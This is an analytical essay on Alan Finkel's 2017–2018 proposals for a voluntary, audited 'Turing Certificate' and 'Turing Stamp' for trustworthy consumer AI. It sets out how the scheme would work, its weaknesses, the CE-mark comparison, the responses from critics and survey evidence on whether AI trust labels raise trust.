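# Alan Finkel's 2018 proposal for a "Turing Certificate" for trustworthy AI

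## How the idea began: Finkel's speeches from November 2017 to September 2018

In May 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed the Turing Certificate, a voluntary scheme for certifying artificial intelligence. A company selling AI products could ask an outside auditor to examine the products and its practices against an agreed ethical standard. If the company passed, it could display a symbol, the Turing Stamp, and buyers could favour it over rivals without one. Nobody appears to have issued a certificate, and the proposal is recorded mainly in speeches and articles from November 2017 to September 2018.

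### An engineer in an advisory post

Finkel made scientific instruments before he worked on AI policy. He took a doctorate in electrical engineering at Monash University in Melbourne, worked as a research fellow in neuroscience, and in 1983 founded Axon Instruments, a California-based maker of precision scientific equipment, according to Creative Innovation's *Dr Alan Finkel AO*, a biography for conference delegates. Axon's devices could pick up the electrical signals of a single neuron. The company also developed a device for surgeons to insert into human brains, and Finkel later cited his experience with that product's quality standards in favour of certification. After Axon was sold in 2004, he co-founded the popular science magazine *Cosmos* and served eight years as Monash's chancellor. He was Chief Scientist from 25 January 2016 to 31 December 2020.

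The Chief Scientist advises the Prime Minister and other ministers and speaks for science in public, a role with influence but very little power. The Australian Government's directory lists the office as a non-statutory advisory structure, meaning that it exists by a minister's decision, not under an act of parliament. Finkel could not write a regulation, license an auditor or order a department to buy only certified software, but he could try to persuade the people who could. He also led formal reviews for government, including one of the national electricity market in 2017, but the career summary on the Chief Scientist's website lists none on AI. He argued for the certificate in speeches and opinion articles.

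### What a trust mark does

A trust mark is a symbol that a product or company carries to show that it meets a stated standard. Finkel's usual example was Fairtrade. Shoppers cannot tell from tasting coffee how much the farmer earned, so those who care have to rely on somebody else's inspection. In a keynote in Sydney, Finkel (2018) explained that the Fairtrade logo means an independent auditor has verified that the farmers received a fair price and that nobody used child or slave labour to produce the coffee. The shopper only needs to recognise the logo and trust the people behind it.

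AI products have the same hidden side. Although anyone can tell whether a voice assistant interpreted a question correctly, hardly anyone can see what the company does with the recording.

A seller can also self-certify, which means declaring that it meets a standard without any outside check. Finkel's first version of the idea had no auditor.

### The Asimov stamp, Melbourne, 14 November 2017

Finkel gave that first version in a speech to Creative Innovation, a three-day conference in Melbourne. The policy consultant Terry Barnes, in *Ci2017* (2018), a paper for the organisers, counted over 600 delegates and more than 40 speakers, from business, government, universities, non-profit groups, the media and the arts. The conference theme was "Human Intelligence 2.0". Finkel (2017), in *Human Intelligence 2.0*, treated human children and AI systems as siblings whom one generation has to bring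 up together and who would have to "play nice… and get along".

Finkel quickly rejected a ban on AI, comparing it to banning electricity or cars. He gave more time to the idea of regulating AI as governments regulate medicines and cars. Those products take years to develop, factories make them in finite numbers, and upgrading them means rebuilding the production line. An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, and its developer can improve it by editing the code and reach a mass audience almost at once. Despite this difference in speed, Finkel saw a place for regulation. He expected self-driving cars to need new road rules, and he wanted penalties for breaking the rules that governed AI.

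Finkel expected AI to need a range of responses, as raising children does. Parents use praise, penalties, lessons, stories and safe places to fail, and they put a few things, such as knives and guns, off limits. At one extreme of Finkel's range were autonomous weapons, which he thought only international treaties could manage. At the other were smartphones and social media platforms, which a United Nations convention was unlikely to cover. For these, he looked for ways to help consumers choose responsibly.

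He proposed the stamp for that everyday end and called it the Asimov, after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose three laws forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself. Companies and research laboratories could use the stamp if they agreed to certain ethical development standards. Governments and consumers could then deal only with "Asimov-compliant providers".

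He told the audience little else about the stamp. He did not say who would write the standards or check that companies kept to them. The only condition for earning the stamp was a company's agreement, which is close to self-certification. He compared it with Fairtrade because shoppers can pick the right coffee without understanding international labour law. Fairtrade also uses auditors, and he added an auditor to his proposal six months later.

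Finkel acknowledged that the stamp would be "woefully inadequate" against lethal drones. He was more confident that industry would want rules. He imagined the head of an AI company who feared a total ban but didn't want a free-for-all either, because investors want to see a path to market and customers want a reason to be confident. He thought such a person would lobby for standards that shut out unprincipled competitors.

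Finkel gave this speech at the Creative Innovation conference in November 2017, and Finkel (2020), in *AI*, gives the year correctly. The confusion over the date comes from his next speech there, on 2 April 2019, when he reminded the audience of what he had asked them at "last year's summit" (Finkel, 2019). That would put the Asimov stamp in 2018, after the Turing Certificate. In the 2019 speech he returned to Asimov but did not mention the certificate. He offered four new laws of robotics, this time for humans, including one, with no stamp attached, that urged developers not to be greedy for data or profits.

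### The spectrum of rules and the gap in it

By May 2018 Finkel had renamed the stamp and added an auditor to the proposal. The earliest known use of "Turing Certificate" is in his *What will it take for us to trust AI?* (2018), an article of 12 May for the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings and has an international readership in business and government. The name honours Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science. Finkel did not explain why he had dropped the reference to Asimov.

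In the same article, Finkel (2018) gave his fullest account of social control. He argued that people trust strangers because a spectrum of rules governs every encounter. The spectrum begins with manners and small incentives for good behaviour, followed by the rules of classrooms and workplaces and the commercial regulation of markets. It then moves through penalties for bad parking, punishments for robbery and assault, and severe punishments for murder and terrorism, and ends with international conventions against weapons of mass destruction. In Sydney six days later, he added the principle behind this order, that rules become more binding as the capacity for harm increases. Across his speeches and articles, he placed various uses of AI on this spectrum.

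| Kind of rule | Human example | Uses of AI he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Manners and customs | Waiting one's turn | Digital assistants, social media |
| Codes, standards, regulation | Medicine, finance, manufactured goods | Medical devices, self-driving cars |
| Criminal law | Robbery, murder | None in particular |
| International treaties | Chemical and biological weapons | Autonomous weapons |

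He saw "a worrying void" in the top row. Nobody had written down what counts as good behaviour when a social media company uses AI, and it was unclear who would build such behaviour into the software. Society might arrive at norms by trial and error, or by what Finkel called "scandal and response", but he doubted that reacting to one crisis after another would produce anything coherent. Medical devices would at least come under existing regulators, though few of their rules were written with AI in mind. Autonomous weapons already had campaigners, including the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had organised an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban.

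Finkel's comparison with manners is attractive, but it doesn't quite fit his remedy, because nobody audits manners. He proposed to fill a gap in manners with something much firmer, a written standard backed by inspectors. On his own scale, that belongs one row further down, with the standards for manufactured goods.

Finkel's placement of social media raises a second difficulty. If a rule's place depends on capacity for harm, putting social media at the light end implies that the harm is small. Yet in the same article he described social media as the use of AI that most concerned the public, and said it had already exposed the limits of current law.

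### Duplex, distrust and the three appearances of 18 May

In the week the article came out, Google demonstrated Duplex, an AI system that phones a business for its user and talks to whoever answers. In the recordings, it booked a haircut and a restaurant table in a human-sounding voice, with a rising inflection and an occasional "mm-hmm". Some observers thought it had passed the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". A machine passes if people judging only by its words take it for a human. Finkel concluded that people would now have a small doubt on every phone call about who or what they were talking to.

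Finkel's idea predated Duplex by six months, and he had not mentioned Duplex in the World Economic Forum article. But Duplex was an example that any audience could understand, and he used it three times on Friday 18 May.

The first was an interview that morning on *AM*, a national current affairs programme on ABC radio, the public broadcaster. The presenter, Kim Landers, asked how any authority could judge the ethics of Google, Facebook and Amazon, companies she held responsible for "massive privacy breaches" (Australia's Chief Scientist, 2018). Finkel agreed that it was a huge challenge and gave the example of an electric kettle. People switch one on without fear, and without having read a 20-page statement from the manufacturer, because of a mark on its base.

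At lunchtime he gave the keynote to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy forum with a largely business membership, at an event in Sydney on AI in the workplace. According to CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI*, the other speakers were Richard Kimber, chief executive of the company Daisee, and Deborah Walker, IBM's head of automation for Australia and New Zealand, who both talked mainly about jobs and skills. The third appearance was an article in The Conversation, a website where academics and other experts write for the general public. Finkel (2018) shortened the keynote for the article and softened it in places, for example by changing his description of AI experts from "a priesthood: a cabal" to "a small community of experts".

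Landers's question reflected the public mood in Australia that autumn. A month earlier, Barnes had written of the shock at learning that Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining firm, had exploited Facebook users' personal data for political gain. Finkel asked his CEDA audience who among them believed that their relationship with social media companies was based on trust and mutual respect. He credited Google with having an ethics board and Microsoft with publishing a 150-page book on human-friendly AI, then asked who was defining the standards or auditing them. His own Asimov stamp would not have settled that question.

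Finkel traced public unease about AI to two causes. The first was lack of information. Only an estimated 22,000 people in the world had doctoral-level training in AI, and companies paid so much for them that universities and public agencies struggled to keep any. Technology firms had sometimes hired away whole university departments. Wherever they worked, the experts often stayed quiet for commercial or security reasons.

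The second was lack of foreknowledge. People hand over data without knowing what others will later be able to do with it. In Finkel's example, someone who uploaded family photographs to Facebook probably did not expect software to name everyone in them, infer their tastes and personality, detect certain genetic disorders and package the results for advertisers. That person also could not take the choice back.

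Finkel offered this diagnosis as a suspicion and cited no survey for it. The certificate could help with the first cause, because an auditor can find out what a company is doing now and vouch for it to people who could never find out themselves. The second cause is harder to address, because an audit reveals little about what the company may do with the same photographs in five years. Finkel wanted auditors to keep checking after the first award, and any help the certificate gave with the second cause would depend mostly on those later checks.

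### Neither a ban nor a free-for-all

Finkel had dismissed a ban in November, and in May he gave his reasons. A ban in Australia would not halt progress, he said, because China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had staked their futures on AI and would not step back. It would also discourage research where he most wanted it, such as at the universities and Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. And it would deprive Australians of the benefits he expected, above all health care tailored to each patient.

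Finkel thought a ban on AI was a real danger. Scientists had already seen "gene" and "chemical" become frightening words, and consumers who could demand chemical-free water might one day demand an AI-free internet. In his view, the quickest way to bring that about was to let unscrupulous or incompetent developers do as they liked until the public lost patience. By this reasoning, anyone who wants AI to flourish has a reason to want rules early.

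That is a sound argument for having rules of some kind. But choosing a voluntary mark over a law required separate reasons, since either would help a country avoid both extremes.

### July and September 2018

On 24 July Finkel opened the Human Rights and Technology Conference in Sydney, where the Australian Human Rights Commission was launching a three-year inquiry into the subject. He described a lunch with his mother and her friend "Aunty Rosa", both in their nineties. He was telling them about Duplex, face recognition in Chinese cities and algorithms that pick out likely offenders when he noticed that Rosa was close to tears. She had survived the Holocaust by hiding for four years in Lithuania, in constant fear of being watched. She asked him how he would protect her granddaughter from a life under surveillance.

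Finkel took his model from in vitro fertilisation, for which Australia had published the world's first national ethical guidelines and had relied on laws, industry codes and social norms that changed with the technology. He argued that AI would need the same mixture, with no "set-and-forget" law. The certificate was one part of it, and he now said explicitly that it would suit only low-risk consumer technologies, such as smartphone apps and digital home assistants. It therefore did not answer Rosa's question, and Finkel did not claim that it did. For government decisions that affect a person's rights, he cited a rule from Michael Pezzullo, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, that an accountable human must always stand behind the decision.

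In September 2018, Finkel returned to the idea in a column for *Cosmos*, a popular science magazine he had helped to found.

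## How the Turing Certificate was meant to work

Finkel never set out the whole scheme in one place. He argued for it most fully in his World Economic Forum article of May 2018 and described most of the procedure in his CEDA keynote six days later. In his July speech on human rights, he also said who would write the standard and which products the mark would suit. Together, these sources describe five steps: an expert body sets a standard, a company applies, independent auditors examine the company, the company displays the stamp, and buyers prefer to buy from it.

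A hypothetical start-up in Brisbane makes a kitchen speaker with a voice assistant that answers questions, orders groceries and, like Google's Duplex, phones restaurants to book tables. Finkel named digital home assistants among the products he had in mind, so this should be an easy case for the scheme.

### From the standard to the stamp

The start-up first needs a standard to meet. In July Finkel proposed that "a designated expert body" write it, working closely with consumer groups and industry. He did not say who would designate the body or who would sit on it. Two years later he said he had raised the certificate with Standards Australia, the country's main standards organisation. He spoke of "tentative steps in the right direction" but did not describe them.

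A bigger gap is that Finkel did not specify what the standard would contain. The start-up's engineers would want to know how long they may keep recordings, whether staff may listen to them, whether the assistant must say it is a machine when it phones the restaurant, and how well it has to understand people with strong accents. Computer Weekly's *Australia's chief scientist calls for AI regulations* noted at the time that Finkel had not explained what a certificate might test or how anyone might run the scheme. He came closest in the World Economic Forum article, where he wrote that manners differ between societies but all aim to make people comfortable through mutual respect, and that AI developers should keep this in mind. An auditor can't do much with that principle until somebody turns it into a specific requirement, such as a 30-day limit on stored recordings, and people who agree on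 the principle may well disagree on the limit.

The start-up then applies and submits both the speaker and its own working methods to what Finkel called an "ethics audit". He expected extra sales to cover the cost, which implies that the applicant pays.

The auditors then look at the product, the company's processes and, later on, its continuing compliance. In the ABC interview, Landers suggested that a clever enough AI could outwit any attempt to regulate it. Finkel answered that this was why nobody could certify an AI product by examining the finished product alone. Auditors also had to examine the design process, to make sure that developers had built in appropriate behaviour from the start. With the kitchen speaker, they might read the design documents to find out who decided what the microphone records and when, which they couldn't learn by talking to the speaker.

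Landers also asked which authority would issue the mark. Finkel said it "could be one of the existing authorities" and pointed to TÜV, a German testing organisation, and to similar companies in Australia. He did not say who would accredit the testers, which means vouching for their competence and is also necessary.

An accreditor now exists for related work. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported that the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand had approved four bodies worldwide to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. One of the four had already certified Revio, a consultancy on cybersecurity and AI risk. Such a certificate would cover the start-up's procedures but not its speaker. The British government was still working out how to support a market in outside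 AI checks when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Finkel's auditors would have needed to find methods, staff and an accreditor seven years earlier, in 2018.

If the speaker and the company both pass, the start-up holds the Turing Certificate and can print the Turing Stamp on the box. Finkel wanted consequences for companies that fell short, and he expected audits to weed out poor behaviour, but he described no procedure for taking a stamp away. If a journalist found a year later that contractors were listening to families through the speakers, someone would have to receive the complaint, decide whether to suspend the certificate during an investigation, and deal with the stamped speakers already in people's homes. Finkel called each certified company "in effect, a Turing ambassador". The other certified companies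 would have a strong interest in how the case was handled, because a scandal at one would make shoppers doubt the stamp on all the rest.

### Why both the company and the product

In the CEDA speech, Finkel said that a washing machine will be the same machine in five years, but an app "may well be radically different in five weeks". Someone who buys software therefore starts a relationship with its developer, and Finkel thought the buyer would want the company that stores the data and writes the upgrades to be "ethical through and through".

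Certifying both the company and the product is the best-reasoned part of the design. Auditors might approve a start-up's kitchen speaker in March, and in April the start-up might send out an update that shares shopping requests with an advertiser. A certificate for the product alone would then describe software no longer in use. A certificate for the company gives the buyer some reason to expect that the April update went through the same careful process as the March version. The product audit is still necessary because a company with good processes can make a bad speaker.

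Finkel did not say which updates would send the start-up back to the auditors. Checking every update would be slow and expensive for a company that releases software weekly. If the auditors came once a year, a harmful change could run for months under a valid stamp. A workable rule would probably exempt small fixes but require the company to report changes in what the speaker records, who receives it or what the assistant can do unprompted. The standard would have to define which changes count as small, and companies would have an incentive to dispute the definition.

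Large companies raise another difficulty. In 2018 the best-known home assistants came from Amazon and Google, which also had many other businesses. If "through and through" meant the whole corporation, a decent speaker could be refused the stamp because of the company's objectionable advertising business. If the auditors looked only at the division that made the speaker, the stamp would cover less than a shopper might think. Finkel's texts don't make clear which he meant.

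### Voluntary entry, compulsory inspection

The start-up could sell its speaker without applying. Finkel thought compulsory certification would be "cumbersome" because AI development is harder to find and follow than manufacturing. Governments can set and enforce compulsory standards for manufacturing because it is visible and happens in a particular place. A voluntary scheme would let responsible companies come forward, including young ones, for whom he thought it better "to grow up with standards than bump into them in your teens".

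A start-up would decide whether to enter the scheme, but an outsider would decide whether it passed. Finkel's earlier Asimov stamp had left both decisions to the company. According to CEDA, he told the audience he had to be "very clear" that "voluntary" did not mean companies would assess themselves. Press coverage sometimes made the scheme sound compulsory. Riley's *Finkel floats an ethical AI plan* opened by reporting a proposal for ethical standards to "be imposed on companies", and only further down quoted Finkel on opting in.

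Finkel's practical argument holds up, within limits. AI development would be as hard for an auditor to track as for a government inspector, but a company that applies for certification has invited the auditor in and has a reason to open its files. The scheme can therefore examine willing companies. A competitor that sells recordings to anyone who asks will not apply, and Finkel proposed no penalty for it beyond the lack of a stamp.

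### What Axon's experience can support

Finkel told CEDA that the first response to any certification scheme is "but that costs money". He had thought the same at Axon Instruments when it was developing its device for the human brain, and he expected a long struggle to meet ISO 9000, the family of international standards for quality management. Instead, he found that the standards gave him "the scaffold" for a competitive company.

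Finkel argued that quality has to be designed in, and that a company cannot achieve it by making products and rejecting the bad ones. He described ISO 9000 as building high expectations into every stage of a product's life, from concept through production to maintenance and replacement, with internal and external auditors checking that the company follows its own system. Axon also followed these practices for its non-medical products, because they made it a better company and gave it a commercial edge. A certified AI company would likewise become better at its work, and customers willing to pay a premium would cover the cost of the audits.

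But ISO 9000 certifies how a company is managed, not whether its results are ethical. An auditor checks that the company has set objectives, written down how it will meet them, and followed those procedures. If the start-up's objective were to collect as much information about each household as it could, it could still do well in a quality audit by having clear procedures, trained staff, careful records and a programme of steady improvement. At Axon, the device's purpose and the regulators' demands had already defined a good result as a device that worked and did not injure the patient. For a home assistant, the expert body would have to define a good result, and Finkel did not say what that definition should be. He did ask for a product audit too, so his proposal went beyond ISO 9000. His experience at Axon is evidence that outside audits can make a company more disciplined, but it is little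 evidence of whether they can make one ethical.

The commercial half of the argument also applies poorly to consumer AI. Axon already had to satisfy medical regulators, so extending the same practices to its other instruments probably cost it less than starting afresh. Its customers could also judge the equipment, because a scientist recording from a neuron soon notices a poor instrument. The family in the kitchen can't tell whether the start-up deletes their recordings, and they will pay extra for deletion only if they care about it and recognise and trust the stamp.

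Finkel gave no figures for the cost of an audit or the size of the premium. In a hypothetical case where an audit costs A$60,000 and a start-up sells 2,000 speakers, it has to recover A$30 on each. A large rival that sells two million could pay ten times as much for its audit and recover it at 30 cents a speaker. Unless the scheme charged small companies less, the start-ups that Finkel wanted to attract would find the stamp hardest to afford.

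### The mark on the kettle

The mark on the base of Finkel's kettle was the CE mark. He told the ABC that it was there because the manufacturer had met "the ISO 9000 test". He said that firms such as TÜV carried out the test by auditing the whole process from concept to finished product, and that companies had to "work very, very hard" to qualify.

That is wrong for a kettle. The European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014) applies to kettles because it covers equipment designed for alternating current between 50 and 1,000 volts. It makes the assessment "solely the obligation of the manufacturer", on the ground that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. The directive does not require an outside body. The kettle's maker assembles the technical documents, carries out the assessment or pays someone to do it, signs a declaration and puts on the mark. The European Union's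 *CE marking*, a guide for businesses, explains that no central European office grants permission.

Finkel's description does fit some other products. According to the European Commission, manufacturers of higher-risk products cannot check safety alone. A notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a national authority, must do it. In most cases it verifies the manufacturer's quality management and the product's design and compliance with the essential requirements. The body's four-digit number then appears beside the CE mark. Medical devices are a typical case, and Finkel had made one. He may have applied what he knew from Axon to the kettle, though he never said so.

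| | The seller checks | An outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| The seller chooses to take part | Asimov stamp | Turing Certificate, Fairtrade |
| The law requires it | CE mark on a kettle | CE mark on many medical devices |

The mistake matters because the kettle example was meant to show that people can trust a product when an independent auditor has certified it. People do trust kettles, but the CE mark on one is the seller's own declaration, which is what Finkel said his certificate would not be. The declaration is credible because the law forbids the sale of dangerous electrical equipment, requires the manufacturer to keep its evidence for ten years, and lets national authorities demand that evidence and check the product. The Turing Stamp would have had an auditor but no such law behind it. If anything, the kettle example supports compulsory rules, with or without an audit.

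A CE mark also covers a product only as it was when it went on the market. That is nearly always enough for a kettle, but for the kitchen speaker it would cover the March software and not any changes made since. Finkel was therefore right to ask for continuing checks, even though his favourite example did not include the kind he described.

### Government as the premium customer

Finkel told CEDA that customers would pay more for certified AI, and he named the government as the customer. He said some agencies were already building AI into staff recruitment, while others were exploring its use in decisions and public services. The contracts would be extremely valuable, he said, "So imagine if government demanded a Turing Stamp." Riley, working from the advance text, quoted him as calling government "a critical investor". Computer Weekly interpreted his remarks as a suggestion that government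 write the certificate into its purchasing rules.

Requiring certification for government contracts would have solved much of the cost problem. A single large buyer can create demand for a mark before the public has heard of it, because suppliers that want its contracts have to get certified whatever consumers think. The scheme would have remained legally voluntary, but companies that depended on government work would have had little choice about joining.

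In July, Finkel limited the certificate to low-risk consumer technologies, which excluded most of that market. Software that screens job applicants or helps an agency decide who receives a service is neither a consumer technology nor low-risk for the people it assesses. The July limit therefore seems to exclude the kinds of AI covered by the contracts that, in May, were meant to provide the premium.

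There are ways to reconcile the two speeches. Government might have required the stamp only for ordinary purchases, such as digital assistants for its offices, but those contracts would be worth less and would send a weaker signal. Or it might have required the stamp from every supplier as a minimum and added stricter checks for recruitment and decisions. The second reading makes good sense, but Finkel did not offer it. In August 2020 he still made both points in one speech, saying that governments could reward ethical AI through the stamp and that the stamp suited only low-risk consumer products.

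If the July limit holds, the Brisbane start-up must earn its premium mainly from households. Somebody must also rule that its speaker is low-risk, and Finkel's own examples in July make that less obvious than he implied. He described Amy Ingram, an AI assistant that arranged meetings and had access to its users' contacts, diaries and emails. He warned that hackers might get at users' secrets through it, or that a government might order it to spy on them. A speaker with a microphone in the kitchen could be abused in the same ways.

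### The Golden Rule and the Platinum Rule

For government decisions about people's rights, Finkel relied on what Pezzullo called the Golden Rule. Under this rule, any loss of a right, privilege or entitlement must "ultimately be linked back to an accountable human decision-maker". If a program cancels someone's welfare payment, for example, a particular official must answer for it.

The word "ultimately" makes the rule loose, since it does not require the official to look at the case first. *iDecide* (Perry, 2019), a Federal Court judge's paper for immigration lawyers, shows how a department could satisfy the rule in form only. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats each of those decisions as the minister's own. The minister is therefore accountable for all of them, including those that no human has seen. Perry called such arrangements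 "highly artificial".

She also discussed a 2018 tax case, *Pintarich*, in which the human link failed in the opposite way. An officer used an automated system to produce a letter, and the taxpayer paid the lump sum stated in it, but the tax office kept charging interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the office could ask for more.

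By 2020 Finkel was interpreting the rule more broadly, as a right to appeal an AI system's decision to a human adjudicator. That would let the person with the cancelled payment appeal, but only after the money had stopped. CathNews, a news digest, reported in 2026 that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had found that automatic cancellations had unlawfully ended income support for almost a thousand Australian jobseekers.

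In his Melbourne speech of April 2019, Finkel (2019) added his own "Platinum Rule": every machine should have an off-switch, and the switch is useless without people trained to know when to use it. The training is the more demanding requirement. An agency that stops a benefits system also stops payments to people who depend on them, so its staff need to recognise a fault serious enough to justify that, and they may not notice one for a long time. Perry gave the example of Colorado, where an error in a benefits system led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

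Neither rule came with a written standard, an auditor or a penalty. Finkel had argued that rules should become more binding as the capacity for harm grows, yet he designed an inspection scheme for home assistants and offered only principles for machines that can take away a person's income. He did not think the principles were enough, calling the Golden Rule "a partial answer" and saying that public servants were looking to the Australian Human Rights Commission to help them work out what it required.

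## Support, objections and evidence on whether such marks work

Richard Kimber of the AI start-up Daisee, who spoke after Finkel at the CEDA event, backed the certificate because he saw the value in "Australia having the best quality AI", according to Government News' *Government should lead AI certification*. He also wanted far more public money for AI. In Riley's *AI ethics gets complicated*, he called the federal budget's $30 million "a toe in the water amount" and said Australia should "over invest" to catch up. Finkel, in the ABC interview published by Australia's Chief Scientist, agreed that the sum was small but called it "a down-payment". He thought Australia was unlikely to lead the world in AI but needed to be "a significant player".

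Kimber was warier about who would write the rules. He told Riley that Australia should be careful not to produce "a sequence of complex legislations", and he wanted an "industry-led cooperative" with contributions from academics, business people and government. He did not mention consumer groups, which Finkel wanted at the table. The omission matters because an AI company would naturally like a standard strict enough to shut out careless rivals but easy enough for it to meet.

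Finkel never seems to have answered Kimber directly, but he gave his view of industry leadership in an interview with the technology news site iTnews on 24 July. *Chief Scientist warns AI could create "parallel society"* (Australia's Chief Scientist, 2018) reports that he praised Google and Salesforce for their "enlightened corporate approaches" but said companies could not be left to interpret ethics for themselves. He said Australians first had to agree on which boundaries legislation should protect. Finkel wanted the certificate as well as laws, whereas Kimber hoped for a cooperative that would make complex laws unnecessary.

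### Shetler on disagreement about ethics

Paul Shetler, a former head of the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, doubted that anyone could certify ethics. He told Riley that people who study ethics all their lives can't agree on what it requires, so nobody should expect AI developers to come up with a stamp for it. He said many of the disagreements are political and opinions change with time and place. He would "rather understand how the AI made the decision it made" than have a government body tell him it was ethical.

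Finkel had a reply to the second half of this, though he did not address it to Shetler. In *Overcoming our mistrust of robots in our homes and workplaces* (Australia's Chief Scientist, 2018), he asked how many consumers have the knowledge or time to vet every AI they encounter, and when his readers had last read the terms and conditions before clicking "Accept". This is a good answer for the kitchen speaker, because an account of how it recognises speech would not tell the family who listens to the recordings. Explanations are more useful to someone who wants to contest a bank's refusal of a loan, and a stamp on the bank's software would do little to help that person.

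Shetler's point about disagreement needs a reply that Finkel did not give. A standard can avoid most philosophical disputes by certifying specific conduct that people with very different moral views can all check, such as keeping to a 30-day limit on recordings.

This reply gets weaker as the requirements become more openly ethical. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, showed 12 people in Switzerland a real label for digital services and asked whether its four criteria covered what they had in mind. Eleven said that security did, nine said the same of data protection, eight of reliability and only two of "fair user interaction". The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that a stamp could work reasonably well for security and privacy while Shetler's objection still held for fairness.

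### Sheldon, driverless cars and the Labor Party

Tony Sheldon, national secretary of the Transport Workers Union (TWU), made the angriest attack. In TWU's *Voluntary certification is way off the mark* (2018), a press release of 6 July, he said that entrepreneurs "driven by profits" were in no position to make up rules that "permit a machine to decide who dies in a car crash". The union cited an Uber driverless car that had killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona earlier that year. It also cited a German law requiring a driver to sit at the wheel, ready to take over. On 2 July, TWU (2018) had quoted Sheldon as saying that economics was driving AI, "not voters and not the community".

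Sheldon was attacking a use of AI for which Finkel had not proposed the stamp. Finkel's plan left self-driving cars to regulation and gave the inspections to auditors, not entrepreneurs. But Sheldon's mistake was understandable, because Finkel did not spell out that the stamp was only for low-risk AI until 24 July, 18 days after the press release.

The union also raised two examples that are harder to answer because they involve ordinary phone apps. In one, hackers took the details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to destroy the data and kept the breach quiet for a year. A company prepared to do that might well hide a breach from a certifier too, and a private auditor has no power to search its offices.

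The other example was food delivery, where Sheldon said companies were getting away with exploitation because regulation had not caught up. A delivery app may pose little risk to the customer and still determine the rider's income. Finkel limited the voluntary scheme to low-risk *consumer* technologies, so it could cover such an app even though a worker had the most to lose. The best reply, which Finkel did not make, is that an AI standard could have protected workers too, just as Fairtrade, his model for the scheme, protects the farmer more than the coffee drinker.

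iTnews' *Chief Scientist's 'Turing stamp' for AI blasted* took the union's attack as a sign that Labor, then in opposition federally, was "poised to reject" the stamp. The article appeared on Friday 6 July 2018, the date of the iTnews newsletter that carried it. It also acknowledged that Labor had no formal position on regulating AI. Its evidence was the TWU's stand and the union's voting strength at the party's national conference that December.

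Labor does not appear to have formally rejected the stamp. Riley's *Labor pledges $3m for AI centre* reported a few weeks later that the party's first move was to promise money for a research centre on AI ethics and the future of work. The December conference then adopted a resolution on AI, printed in Riley's *Labor confronts AI underspending*. It called for "appropriate ethical and legal regulation", a review of government algorithms, and reporting on how the algorithms of ride-sharing and food delivery platforms affect incomes and prices. The resolution did not mention the stamp or any other voluntary certificate. iTnews was therefore right about the party's direction, but its claim that Labor had rejected the stamp was wrong, or at least unsupported. The Labor government did announce mandatory standards for AI in July 2026, according to *ALP National Conference endorses Fair AI Taskforce*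 (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gadens.

### Stoljar on machines that think and machines that mimic

Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thought that Finkel had conflated two meanings of "AI". His 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence* calls them psychological AI and technological AI. Psychological AI is part of the attempt to explain human abilities, such as speaking and reasoning, by the computational systems that produce them. If a machine could have those systems, it would really think. Technological AI, such as driverless cars and advertising software, only duplicates or mimics what people do.

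Stoljar argued that psychological AI, meaning machines that think, raises a new moral problem but not a pressing one, because the likelihood of such a machine was "extremely remote". He thought technological AI, meaning machines that mimic thinking, raises pressing problems of an old kind, which Charlie Chaplin had already portrayed in *Modern Times*. Finkel's certificate was aimed at technological AI, but Finkel talked of rules that would let people trust AI "just as they allow us to trust our fellow humans". Stoljar rejected this for both kinds of AI. Thinking machines did not yet need such rules, and with machines that mimic thinking, people should direct their trust at "the human beings that make and use them". He still said the certificate "may be helpful".

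The premise that thinking machines are remote is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2020, because AI systems now carry out long pieces of intellectual work that no machine could do when Stoljar wrote. This doesn't refute him outright. His test was whether a machine has the kind of computational systems that underlie human thought, and a machine could match human results by other means. He also cited machines' inhuman mistakes as evidence that they work differently inside. But he based his confidence on how intricate human thought is and how poorly scientists understand it, and engineers have since made great progress without first gaining that understanding. His two categories also leave little room for a system that reasons well but not in the way humans do.

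His point about trust mostly holds. Whether or not the kitchen speaker thinks, people at the company decide how long to keep the recordings, and a court can hold the company responsible. But when a system behaves in ways its makers neither chose nor foresaw, their good character is not enough, and somebody has to test the system itself.

Finkel's design fits this quite well, since he wanted auditors to examine the company as well as the product. In the ABC interview he said the issue Duplex raised was "what are our expectations from the companies who are providing these products?" The design doesn't cover the other people Stoljar mentioned, those who use AI. An employer could buy certified software and use it to spy on staff, and the developer's certificate would still be valid.

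### Whether labels raise trust

Finkel offered no evidence that shoppers would respond to a stamp. Researchers have since tested AI labels on the public, with mixed results.

Scharowski and colleagues studied the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which closely resembles the Turing Certificate. Companies apply for the label voluntarily, outside auditors check a service against 35 criteria, and successful applicants hold the label for three years, with two further audits in that time. The researchers surveyed 302 people, matched to the Swiss census by age and gender. Participants chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendation, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same systems again, this time as labelled products.

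Average trust rose from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes cases and from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes ones. When asked where they would prefer a label, 63 per cent of participants chose their high-stakes case and 22 per cent their low-stakes case. This preference fits poorly with Finkel's proposal, which limited the stamp to low-risk products. The label may not account for all of the gains in trust, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, and people who have just read about a label can guess what the second rating is for.

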